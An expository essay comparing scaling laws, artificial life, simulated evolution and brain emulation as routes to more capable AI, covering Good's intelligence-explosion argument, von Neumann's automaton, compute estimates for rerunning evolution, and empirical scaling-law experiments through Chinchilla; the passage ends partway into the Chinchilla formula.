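# Scaling laws, simulation and artificial life as routes to more capable AI

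## The two accounts and what each would have to show

Scaling laws and artificial life come from separate research traditions, and each offers an explanation of how machines could become more capable. A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually with a simple mathematical form, that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Research on scaling laws guided the development of today's large language models. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as self-copying and evolution, by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. The field has produced populations of evolving programs and a long-running argument that intelligence could arise in a machine as it did in nature, without a designer.

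Both traditions bear on whether AI systems can keep becoming more capable, and on whether the systems could come to produce those gains themselves. The second is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

### The scaling account

A neural network computes with many simple connected units and learns the strengths of the connections from examples. Connectionism is the older name for this approach, and any system that uses it, including a language model, is connectionist. For most of AI's history, the alternative was to write human knowledge into the program by hand.

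*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known short case against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand. Sutton, a specialist in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had won by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a cruder method using far more computation overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of specialists who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced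 hand-made edge detectors. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's cases are all successes that he picked in hindsight, and he does not count the times more computation failed to help. The winning systems also started with some built-in structure. Sutton grants that vision networks, for example, keep convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image. The essay makes a good case for building in less structure, but it gives no rate at which capability should rise with computation.

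The measured curves show how fast models improve with scale. The essayist who writes as Gwern built a broader thesis on them after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) credits a few early connectionists with the idea that intelligence results from applying simple units and learning rules to varied experience at a sufficient scale. In the strong version of the hypothesis, developers need only find an architecture that scales and then train ever larger copies of it. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and computation mainly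 helps them search. The difference matters for self-directed growth because the weak version still depends on human inventors.

### Loss, compute and power laws

Loss is the average prediction error that training reduces. For a network predicting the next character of an English text, it can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single coin toss. In Gwern's description of training, a network guessing at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. The loss falls to about 5 bits once the network has learned letter frequencies, and to 3 to 4 with spelling and punctuation. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task have a loss of about 0.7 bits.

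The late gains look tiny when measured in bits per character. A network that always matches "he" and "she" to the right name beats one that guesses between them by less than 0.02 bits per character. The most contested step in the scaling account concerns these small differences. Gwern reasons that once a network has exhausted the easy statistics, it can cut its error further only by getting harder things right, such as which character in a story is dead or what a freezer does to ice cream, so a network whose loss kept falling would have to acquire something like understanding. He also lists ways this could fail: the world may not hold enough text, the necessary network may be impossibly large, or the network may keep learning surface facts forever. His reply is that GPT-3 worked, which is fair evidence for the range that GPT-3 covered and weaker evidence for what lies beyond it.

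Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A power law is a relation y = a·x^k, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by another fixed factor. Gwern takes the following one from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula measures loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so its values are not comparable with the bits per character above. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, so three such increases lower it to 1.55, then 1.39, then 1.24.

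Each tenfold increase in compute thus removes about 10.5 per cent of the remaining loss. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The improvement is predictable but expensive, so the account depends on somebody continuing to pay, or on computation continuing to get cheaper. The formula also does not predict abilities. Gwern asked himself what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, and answered that he did not know.

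### The simulation and artificial life account

The computer scientist Christopher Langton gave artificial life its name. His *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata* (1986) explored whether life could emerge from artificial molecules in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. In September 1987 he gathered 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others at Los Alamos for the field's first workshop. In his preface to the proceedings, excerpted in *An Artificial Life Anthology* (jsr, 2026), he wrote that the participants had found they shared an approach, which was to build from the bottom up with simple local rules and whole populations, and to let the system's behaviour emerge rather than specify it.

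The reasoning behind this programme is clearest in a later essay, Langton's *Artificial Life*. Langton argues that biologists cannot easily tell what is essential to life from what is an accident of Earth's history, because they have only one example to generalise from. He proposes making other examples in order to study "life-as-it-could-be". He also argues that, for many machines, only trial and error can reveal what behaviour a specification will produce, or which specification will produce a wanted behaviour. If he is right, evolution, which is trial and error on an enormous scale, is a serious way to produce complicated machines and may be the only way to produce some of them.

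Langton contrasted this with AI, where in his view researchers had briefly tried neural networks and then settled for serial programs unlike anything in nature. His criticism fitted the hand-written AI of the time, but it applies less to the large networks that came later, which are highly parallel and learn.

His own aim was a general theory of life. The route to intelligence needs a further argument, roughly that natural evolution produced intelligent animals without a designer, through copying, variation and selection. A computer can carry out all three, so under the right conditions it could produce intelligence again. The argument is weakest on those conditions, since nobody has a complete list of what evolution on Earth needed, and it took an extremely long time. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good called a baby the product of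 billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

The argument holds only if simulated evolution is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more complex results instead of settling down or repeating itself. The opposite is saturation, where the process keeps running but stops producing gains or novelty. Life on Earth is the standard example of open-endedness. Experiments with digital organisms, in systems such as Tierra and Avida, are attempts to produce a second example. These organisms are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory or processor time.

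"Simulation" has three meanings in this literature (the hypothesis that we ourselves live in a simulation is a separate subject). It can mean simulating evolution, as just described, in the hope of finding designs that nobody had in mind. It can mean simulating a brain, which is closer to copying than to discovery because the design already exists and the work is to measure it and run it on a computer. In the 1960s, Good estimated that this would cost ten dollars per artificial neuron and a hundred billion dollars for a whole person. It can also mean simulating a world, such as a game or a model of physics, to train an artificial agent, which gathers experience there far faster than it could outside. Sutton's example, from chess and Go, is self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself.

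This last meaning applies to both accounts, because a simulated world also turns compute into training data. Evolution is also a kind of search, which is one of Sutton's two scalable methods. The accounts differ mainly in what people have to supply. The scaling account requires data, a training goal and a growing budget, while the simulation account requires only starting conditions, after which the process should need little further help.

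### Good's argument and the three grades of self-directed growth

Self-directed growth is improvement in capability that the system itself brings about. The classic argument for it is again Good's. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The 1962 essay had already sketched this loop, in which people would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

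Good expected the first such machine to be connectionist, with "vast artificial neural circuitry", and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. His argument about what happens next does not depend on how the machine is made, so it applies equally to an evolved machine or a simulated brain.

The definition implies a first round of improvement, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. But it doesn't imply that improvement will be "explosive", by which Good meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. For that, each round must make the next one easier by more than the problems get harder, and Good gives no reason to think it would. He recognized that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but in 1962 he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An associate editor of the volume added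 a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

Good's argument runs together several things that can occur separately, and it helps to grade them.

Autonomous search, the weakest grade, finds improvements that no person specified, under rules and goals that people set. For example, an online shop's software might try different page layouts on visitors and keep whichever sells most. People chose sales as the goal and decided which parts of the page could vary, but the software found the winning layout.

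In self-modification, the system changes its own code or its successor's training so that it or its successor becomes better at making further improvements. An everyday example is a student who works out a better way to study, which makes everything she learns afterwards easier. The shop's software never reaches this grade, however many layouts it tries, because it gets no better at trying them.

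Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human labour and hardware, stay constant. Compounding savings grow this way, because each year's interest is larger than the last even without new deposits. An account whose owner deposits more each month may look the same on a chart, but its acceleration comes from the increasing deposits.

A system can reach one grade and stop there. The student's new method may double her pace once and then yield no further gains, which is self-modification followed by saturation.

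### What each account would have to show

| Grade | Scaling account | Simulation and artificial life account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous search | Loss falls as predicted at sizes beyond those used to fit the curve, and lower loss brings useful abilities that nobody trained for directly | Evolving programs or agents arrive at working designs that their programmers did not write, and keep doing so without saturating |
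| Self-modification | A model changes the code, data or training of its successor, and the successor is better at making such changes | Evolving programs improve the way they themselves copy, vary or learn, or a simulated brain improves the simulation that runs it |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Capability rises faster and faster with chips and human researchers held constant | Novelty or capability accumulates faster and faster on fixed hardware, with nobody adjusting the rules |

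Self-modification should be judged by whether a successor is better at improving models, which higher scores in mathematics or programming don't establish, even though they make it a better model. The direct test is to have the old and new models each work on a further successor with equal resources, then compare the results. Running a simulated brain, however fast, is not enough to pass this test.

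The hardest requirement is holding the inputs constant. Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, which happens through the work of chip designers and manufacturers outside the system. Gwern described a "virtuous cycle" at OpenAI, in which capable models attract funding that buys the compute for more capable models. This feedback loop may be powerful, but it runs through investors and hardware, so the growth is not self-sustaining by the definition used here. A scaling law could hold over ten more orders of magnitude and still leave the top grade untested, because it describes what happens when someone adds compute. An evolutionary experiment whose progress restarts whenever the experimenter enlarges the world or rewrites the scoring also leaves it untested. To test the top grade, researchers need either an experiment that freezes the outside inputs or a model good enough to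 separate their contribution from the system's own.

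## Arguments in principle: self-reproducing machines, evolution and brain emulation

Some arguments for self-improving machines were made before there was any system on which to test them. They address whether a machine could produce a more capable machine at all. Manufacturing gives some reason to doubt it, since a factory that makes lathes is far more complicated than a lathe. Living things are an exception, because a lineage can grow more complicated over the generations without anyone's help. In five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to do the same.

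### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann's design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The constructor can build any machine from a stock of simple parts by following a coded description on the tape. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller makes the constructor build the machine that the tape describes, makes the copier duplicate the tape, then puts the copy into the new machine and starts it.

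Let D be A, B and C together, and let I(X) be a tape that describes machine X. If D holds the tape I(D), then A builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C joins the new machine to the new tape, so the offspring is D + I(D), the same as the parent.

The design works because the machine uses its tape in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The tape therefore needs to describe only D, the machine without the tape. A tape that also described itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, though biologists worked out the details only after von Neumann's lectures.

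Inheritance follows from this double use of the tape. If an accident damages a machine's constructor but not its tape, the machine may build badly or stop building, but any design it passes on is unchanged. If an accident instead changes the tape from I(D) to I(D + F), where F is some extra device, A builds D + F and B copies the altered tape. The offspring, D + F + I(D + F), has F in addition to everything its parent had, and its own offspring will have F too. A builds whatever the tape describes, so the parent's complexity does not limit how complex F can be.

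The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe von Neumann as looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines reproduce and may also become more complex. Self-copying alone is easy, since a growing crystal does it. His automaton is often remembered as a proof that a machine can copy itself, and the notes attribute this misunderstanding to the posthumous 1966 book, edited by Arthur Burks, that contains the detailed version, built in a cellular automaton. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, also separates the two problems, calling machine self-reproduction "Burks' Problem" and treating the growth of complexity as von Neumann's own. The design supports McMullin, because it includes a constructor that can build other machines, which a machine that only had to copy itself would not need.

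Von Neumann therefore answered the doubt about lathes, but his result gives no rate. The extra device F came from an accidental change to the tape, and most such changes would ruin it, because a change in the part describing A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. The automaton also sits in empty space with no competitors, and it is so fragile that a stray signal from a neighbour could stop it, so natural selection cannot operate. The design does bear on self-modification. Because the tape also describes the constructor and copier, an altered tape could in principle produce offspring that build and copy better than their parents. Experiments with self-copying programs can test whether this happens in practice.

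### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution on Earth did have selection, and it produced intelligence. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) argues from two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI within centuries. Engineers have some foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to get there much faster.

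Chalmers allows that an opponent could reject this argument by holding that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to duplicate. He also admits that every route to AI had so far proved harder than its pioneers expected. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In the first, the success of evolution's blind search indicates that workable designs for intelligence cannot be very rare, so engineers will find one by some method. In the second, engineers repeat the search itself by running simulated evolution on fast computers. The first version depends on how good engineers are, and evolution is not evidence of that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone optimistic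 enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument. The second version depends on the amount of compute. Both assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

That shared assumption is less safe than it looks. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where it evolved. It is therefore unclear whether people's own existence is evidence for the first case over the second.

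The answer depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who exist. Your chance of being in those rooms is then 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by a hundred to one before you consider your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

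SIA favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves by a factor of about 10^1000, because a universe in which intelligence is common contains that many times more people in our position. This would outweigh almost any biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any credence to an infinite number of observers like us should be certain that they exist, which many people will take as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under SSA, if we are treated as a random draw from all evolved intelligent beings, both hypotheses predict our existence equally well, so our existence is not evidence for either. The argument then needs facts about evolution that the selection effect does not guarantee.

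Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, offers evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and good memories, and they make some use of tools. The lineage of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have a sense of number. The evolution of fairly clever animals from the first nervous systems therefore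 does not look like a freak event.

The evidence covers only that stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the unlikely step. The brains of octopuses or crows could also work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to conversation. No second species has reached the human level. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to reach it would probably occupy the niche and shut out the rest. This is reasonable, but it means that the absence of a second species is not evidence either way.

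The timing of evolution supplies a separate check. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T, the share that finishes by time t is therefore:

(t/T)^n

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 22 per cent of successful planets would have completed them as early as Earth did. With twenty, the share is about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it is less than one in a billion. Our evolution is therefore very unlikely to have required hundreds of hard steps. The same model implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

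But the formula depends only on the number of hard steps, not on their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave the same timing as a step that usually takes twenty billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter had even used Earth's timing to argue that intelligence is rare, since there is no obvious reason why the typical time needed to evolve it should be close to the lifetime of a star. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence under SSA is mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the argument. The prospects for engineers are a little better, because they can skip some of the steps that may have been hardest. For example, a computer runs on mains electricity, so they do not have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

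### The compute that evolution used

Repeating the search is practical only if enough compute is available. Cotra (2020), then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of the amount needed in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report uses quantities from biology to guess how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of these quantities, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever performed.

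She gets it by multiplying two numbers. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any one moment, she takes the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a small worm that she credits with 10^4 FLOP per second, and supposes that 10^21 such animals were alive at a time. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second, and the total is:

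10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^19 insects with as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5 each, and add a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons running for a billion years. The computing power needed to simulate one neuron is very uncertain. A simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and a still more detailed one takes thousands of times more than that, while a coarse model of whole groups of neurons might need only one or a few per neuron. They conclude that simulating all of this in one year would take a computer with a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals comparable to Cotra's are 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end looks too low, since simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years at one operation per second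 each already takes 3 × 10^41.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, put the largest training run for which it had an estimate in 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger. If the largest run grew fivefold every year, the time needed to close the gap would be:

log(2 × 10^14) / log 5 = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years

The table repeats the calculation for other totals. Its last column uses a slower rate, the tenfold improvement every 6.7 years that Shulman and Bostrom give for ordinary computers. This is roughly the rate to expect if hardware improves but budgets stay the same.

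| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of the 2025 run | Years at fivefold a year | Years at tenfold per 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^11 | 17 | 79 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 20 | 96 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 | 35 | 166 |
| Cotra, with a search 10^5 times more efficient | 10^36 | 2 × 10^9 | 13 | 62 |
| Cotra, with a search 10^10 times more efficient | 10^31 | 2 × 10^4 | 6 | 29 |

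If training compute grows fivefold a year, thirteen orders of magnitude of uncertainty about evolution shift the date by less than twenty years. The growth rate matters more, and nobody could fund fivefold growth for that long. Over twenty years, compute would have to grow by fourteen orders of magnitude, and hardware improving at the slower rate would supply about three of them. Larger budgets would have to supply the other eleven, raising the cost of a training run from 100 million dollars to around 10^19 dollars, roughly a hundred thousand times the world's yearly output. The twenty-year figure is therefore a useful measure of the gap but a poor forecast.

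A rerun of evolution is therefore out of reach unless engineers can search much more efficiently than nature did, and there are good reasons to think they can. Natural selection did not specifically target intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites, and it often worked against larger brains because they need more energy and mature more slowly. Evolution also kept repeating mutations that had always been fatal. Cotra adds that natural populations were as large as their surroundings could feed, which is probably far larger than the search needed, and that an animal's survival is a very noisy test of its abilities. An engineer could use small populations and test directly for reasoning. The total saving is unknown, and Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the evolution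 anchor leaves 10^16 FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of their day could perform in one second. The saving is too uncertain to support a claim that simulated evolution will soon succeed, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would be enough.

Cotra's one piece of evidence that the savings are large is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. On her figures, animal nervous systems together performed that much computation in under a second, so a search no better than evolution should have produced something on the level of the earliest jellyfish-like animals. AlphaStar was plainly much better than that at its one task. But its designers chose its architecture, and it learned by methods other than simulated evolution, so the comparison supports engineering in general more than evolving programs.

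The estimates could also be too low, because they count the computation for neurons but not for the animals' environment. Nature provided a physically realistic environment, which a simulation would have to compute. If a simulation used as much computation for the environment as for the neurons, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. That is enough for video game physics but far too little to simulate chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. If they are wrong and intelligence needs something close to real physics, there is no useful upper limit on the computation required.

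In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, but found it hard to make progress. They instead took the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the work is a draft, and using the theoretical minimum energy per operation would have raised the bounds by four to six orders of magnitude.

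Cotra put only about 10 per cent of her probability on the evolution anchor. She thought it about 90 per cent likely that this amount of compute or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, given suitable data and environments. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that this date no longer seems plausible, but credits her with being right about scaling. Developers made faster progress than she expected by training networks on data, using a tiny fraction of evolution's compute. Their success makes Chalmers's conclusion more believable, although nobody has repeated the evolutionary process on which he based it.

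### Brain emulation

Emulating a brain would avoid the search altogether. Chalmers's argument for this route has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation of it would be an AI. Philosophers have disputed each of them. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more than machines, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a system that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might lack a mind even if it behaved exactly like a person. The argument about capability doesn't depend on whether they are right, because a system that does everything a scientist does will have the same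 effects whether or not it is conscious.

In practice, the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by noting that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, which is again an argument about possibility. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) acknowledge in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, that a computation can be possible in theory but not feasible. They try to say what emulating a brain would involve.

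To emulate a brain, a laboratory first scans it in fine detail, normally by preserving and slicing it. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing each cell, finding the synapses (the connections between neurons), identifying cell types and estimating the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the model along with a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain needs input and output to do much. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model an emulation if it reproduces all the relevant internal workings of the brain, and a simulation if it reproduces only some of them. They count an emulation as successful if it behaves within the range expected of the original brain, even if it doesn't predict exactly what that brain would have done, because even three neurons can behave chaotically.

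The plan is attractive because nobody has to understand intelligence. A complete inventory of the parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours would be enough, just as a person can copy a text in a language they cannot read. The difficulty is knowing which properties are relevant. The figures per neuron given above imply that emulating a human brain, with just under 10^11 neurons, would take about 10^14 FLOP per second using simple neurons, 10^17 using electrically realistic ones, and 10^20 or more with finer detail. The largest supercomputers of 2025 exceed 10^18, so the hardware already exists if either of the first two levels of detail is sufficient.

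Laboratories have made the most progress on scanning. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times that volume. The MICrONS researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, so modellers can check their translation against those recordings.

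A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts, how it changes with learning, or what the chemicals in the surrounding tissue do. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly diagram into a running model by giving every neuron the same simple firing rule. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, which is encouraging because such a crude rule worked at all. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, though, it simulates some of the fly's circuits and is well short of an emulation of the fly.

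If emulation of a human brain eventually succeeds, the result would match the person who was scanned, and a more accurate scan would only make the match closer. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve in a way that yields more intelligent systems, and he doubts that emulation qualifies. He compares it with biological reproduction, which also creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to exceed it. By contrast, designers can improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer.

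An emulation could still run fast. At a hundred times human speed, an emulated chemist would do a century of thinking in a year, but she would have the same blind spots and reach only the ideas she could have reached in a century at normal speed. Chalmers therefore treats speed and intelligence as independent. He describes a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which machine minds design the chips they run on. If each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, is four years. Physics permitting, speed would grow without limit within those four years, without any mind becoming more intelligent. This assumes that each doubling needs no more thought than the last, which is a question for growth models, and that chip factories speed up along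 with the designers.

Emulations might lead to greater intelligence indirectly. Researchers could alter an emulated brain and keep the changes that helped, without the limits on experimenting with a living person. They might also learn from it how the brain works and use that to design something better. Chalmers thinks both are plausible, and counts them as separate routes that emulation would assist. Copying would also help, because one good researcher could become a thousand. But on a fixed stock of chips, a thousand copies would each run at a thousandth of the speed of one, so the total amount of thinking would stay the same until somebody added hardware or the copies found a way to run a brain with less computation.

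## Training experiments: how performance grows with size, data and compute

Researchers have trained neural networks of many sizes and measured how much each increase improved them, whereas nobody has rerun evolution or emulated a human brain. These measurements are the main evidence for the scaling account. They show how far the loss of larger networks keeps following a curve fitted to smaller ones. They also provide some evidence on the harder question of which abilities a lower loss brings.

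### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers train a series of small networks, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger network. They then train the larger network to check the prediction. This check is essential because many curves can fit the small networks' losses closely but predict different losses for larger networks.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted their curves to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept one size, 268 million, for the final test. At each size, they tried random hyperparameters and kept the best. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. With 4 or 16 tries at each size, there was no curve worth fitting. With 64, the scaling law was visible but imprecise, and they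 needed 256 to make it accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including a good setting at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger. Too little tuning makes small models look worse than they are, which can exaggerate the benefit of size. Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors in the fitted constants compound as predictions extrapolate further, so even a careful small experiment predicts the trend better than the exact loss of a large model.

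### The first laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the first broad set of such experiments, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on subsets of data, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each subset they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on examples outside the training set. The work used about fifty years of processor time.

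In all four fields the error fell as a power law of the amount of data, but much more slowly than theory had predicted. Theorists expected exponents of −0.5 or −1. For language models that predict whole words, the measured exponent was −0.066, so halving the error would take nearly 40,000 times the data. For image recognition it was −0.309, so about nine times the data would be enough. Hestness and colleagues divided the full curve into three stages: with very little data a model can only guess, then the error falls as a power law, and eventually it should level off at a floor set by mislabelled examples and real unpredictability. None of the real applications they tested reached that floor.

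They also compared two quite different designs for word prediction and found almost the same exponent for both. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so its percentage advantage stayed the same as they added data.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI extended the method to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss fell as a power law of model size, of data and of compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. For compute the exponent was about −0.050, close to the value that OpenAI later reported for GPT-3. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. They saw no flattening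 in the range they tested, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Kaplan and colleagues used the fitted curves to recommend how developers should divide compute between model size and training data. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used about as many for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

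*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that Kaplan and colleagues' advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, developers should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times the data. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned all their runs for the same length and measured losses partway through. A model measured partway through a run has not yet had the small final steps, so its loss is worse than that of a model whose run was planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues instead matched the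 learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

They tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. This is strong evidence for the prediction, because Chinchilla was over four times the size of the largest model used in the fit. Scaling laws can still fail in practice. Loss fell smoothly in the earlier experiments, but developers who relied on them used their compute inefficiently for about two years.

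### A worked prediction and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss per token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to learn from the error, so the total training compute is C ≈ 6ND.

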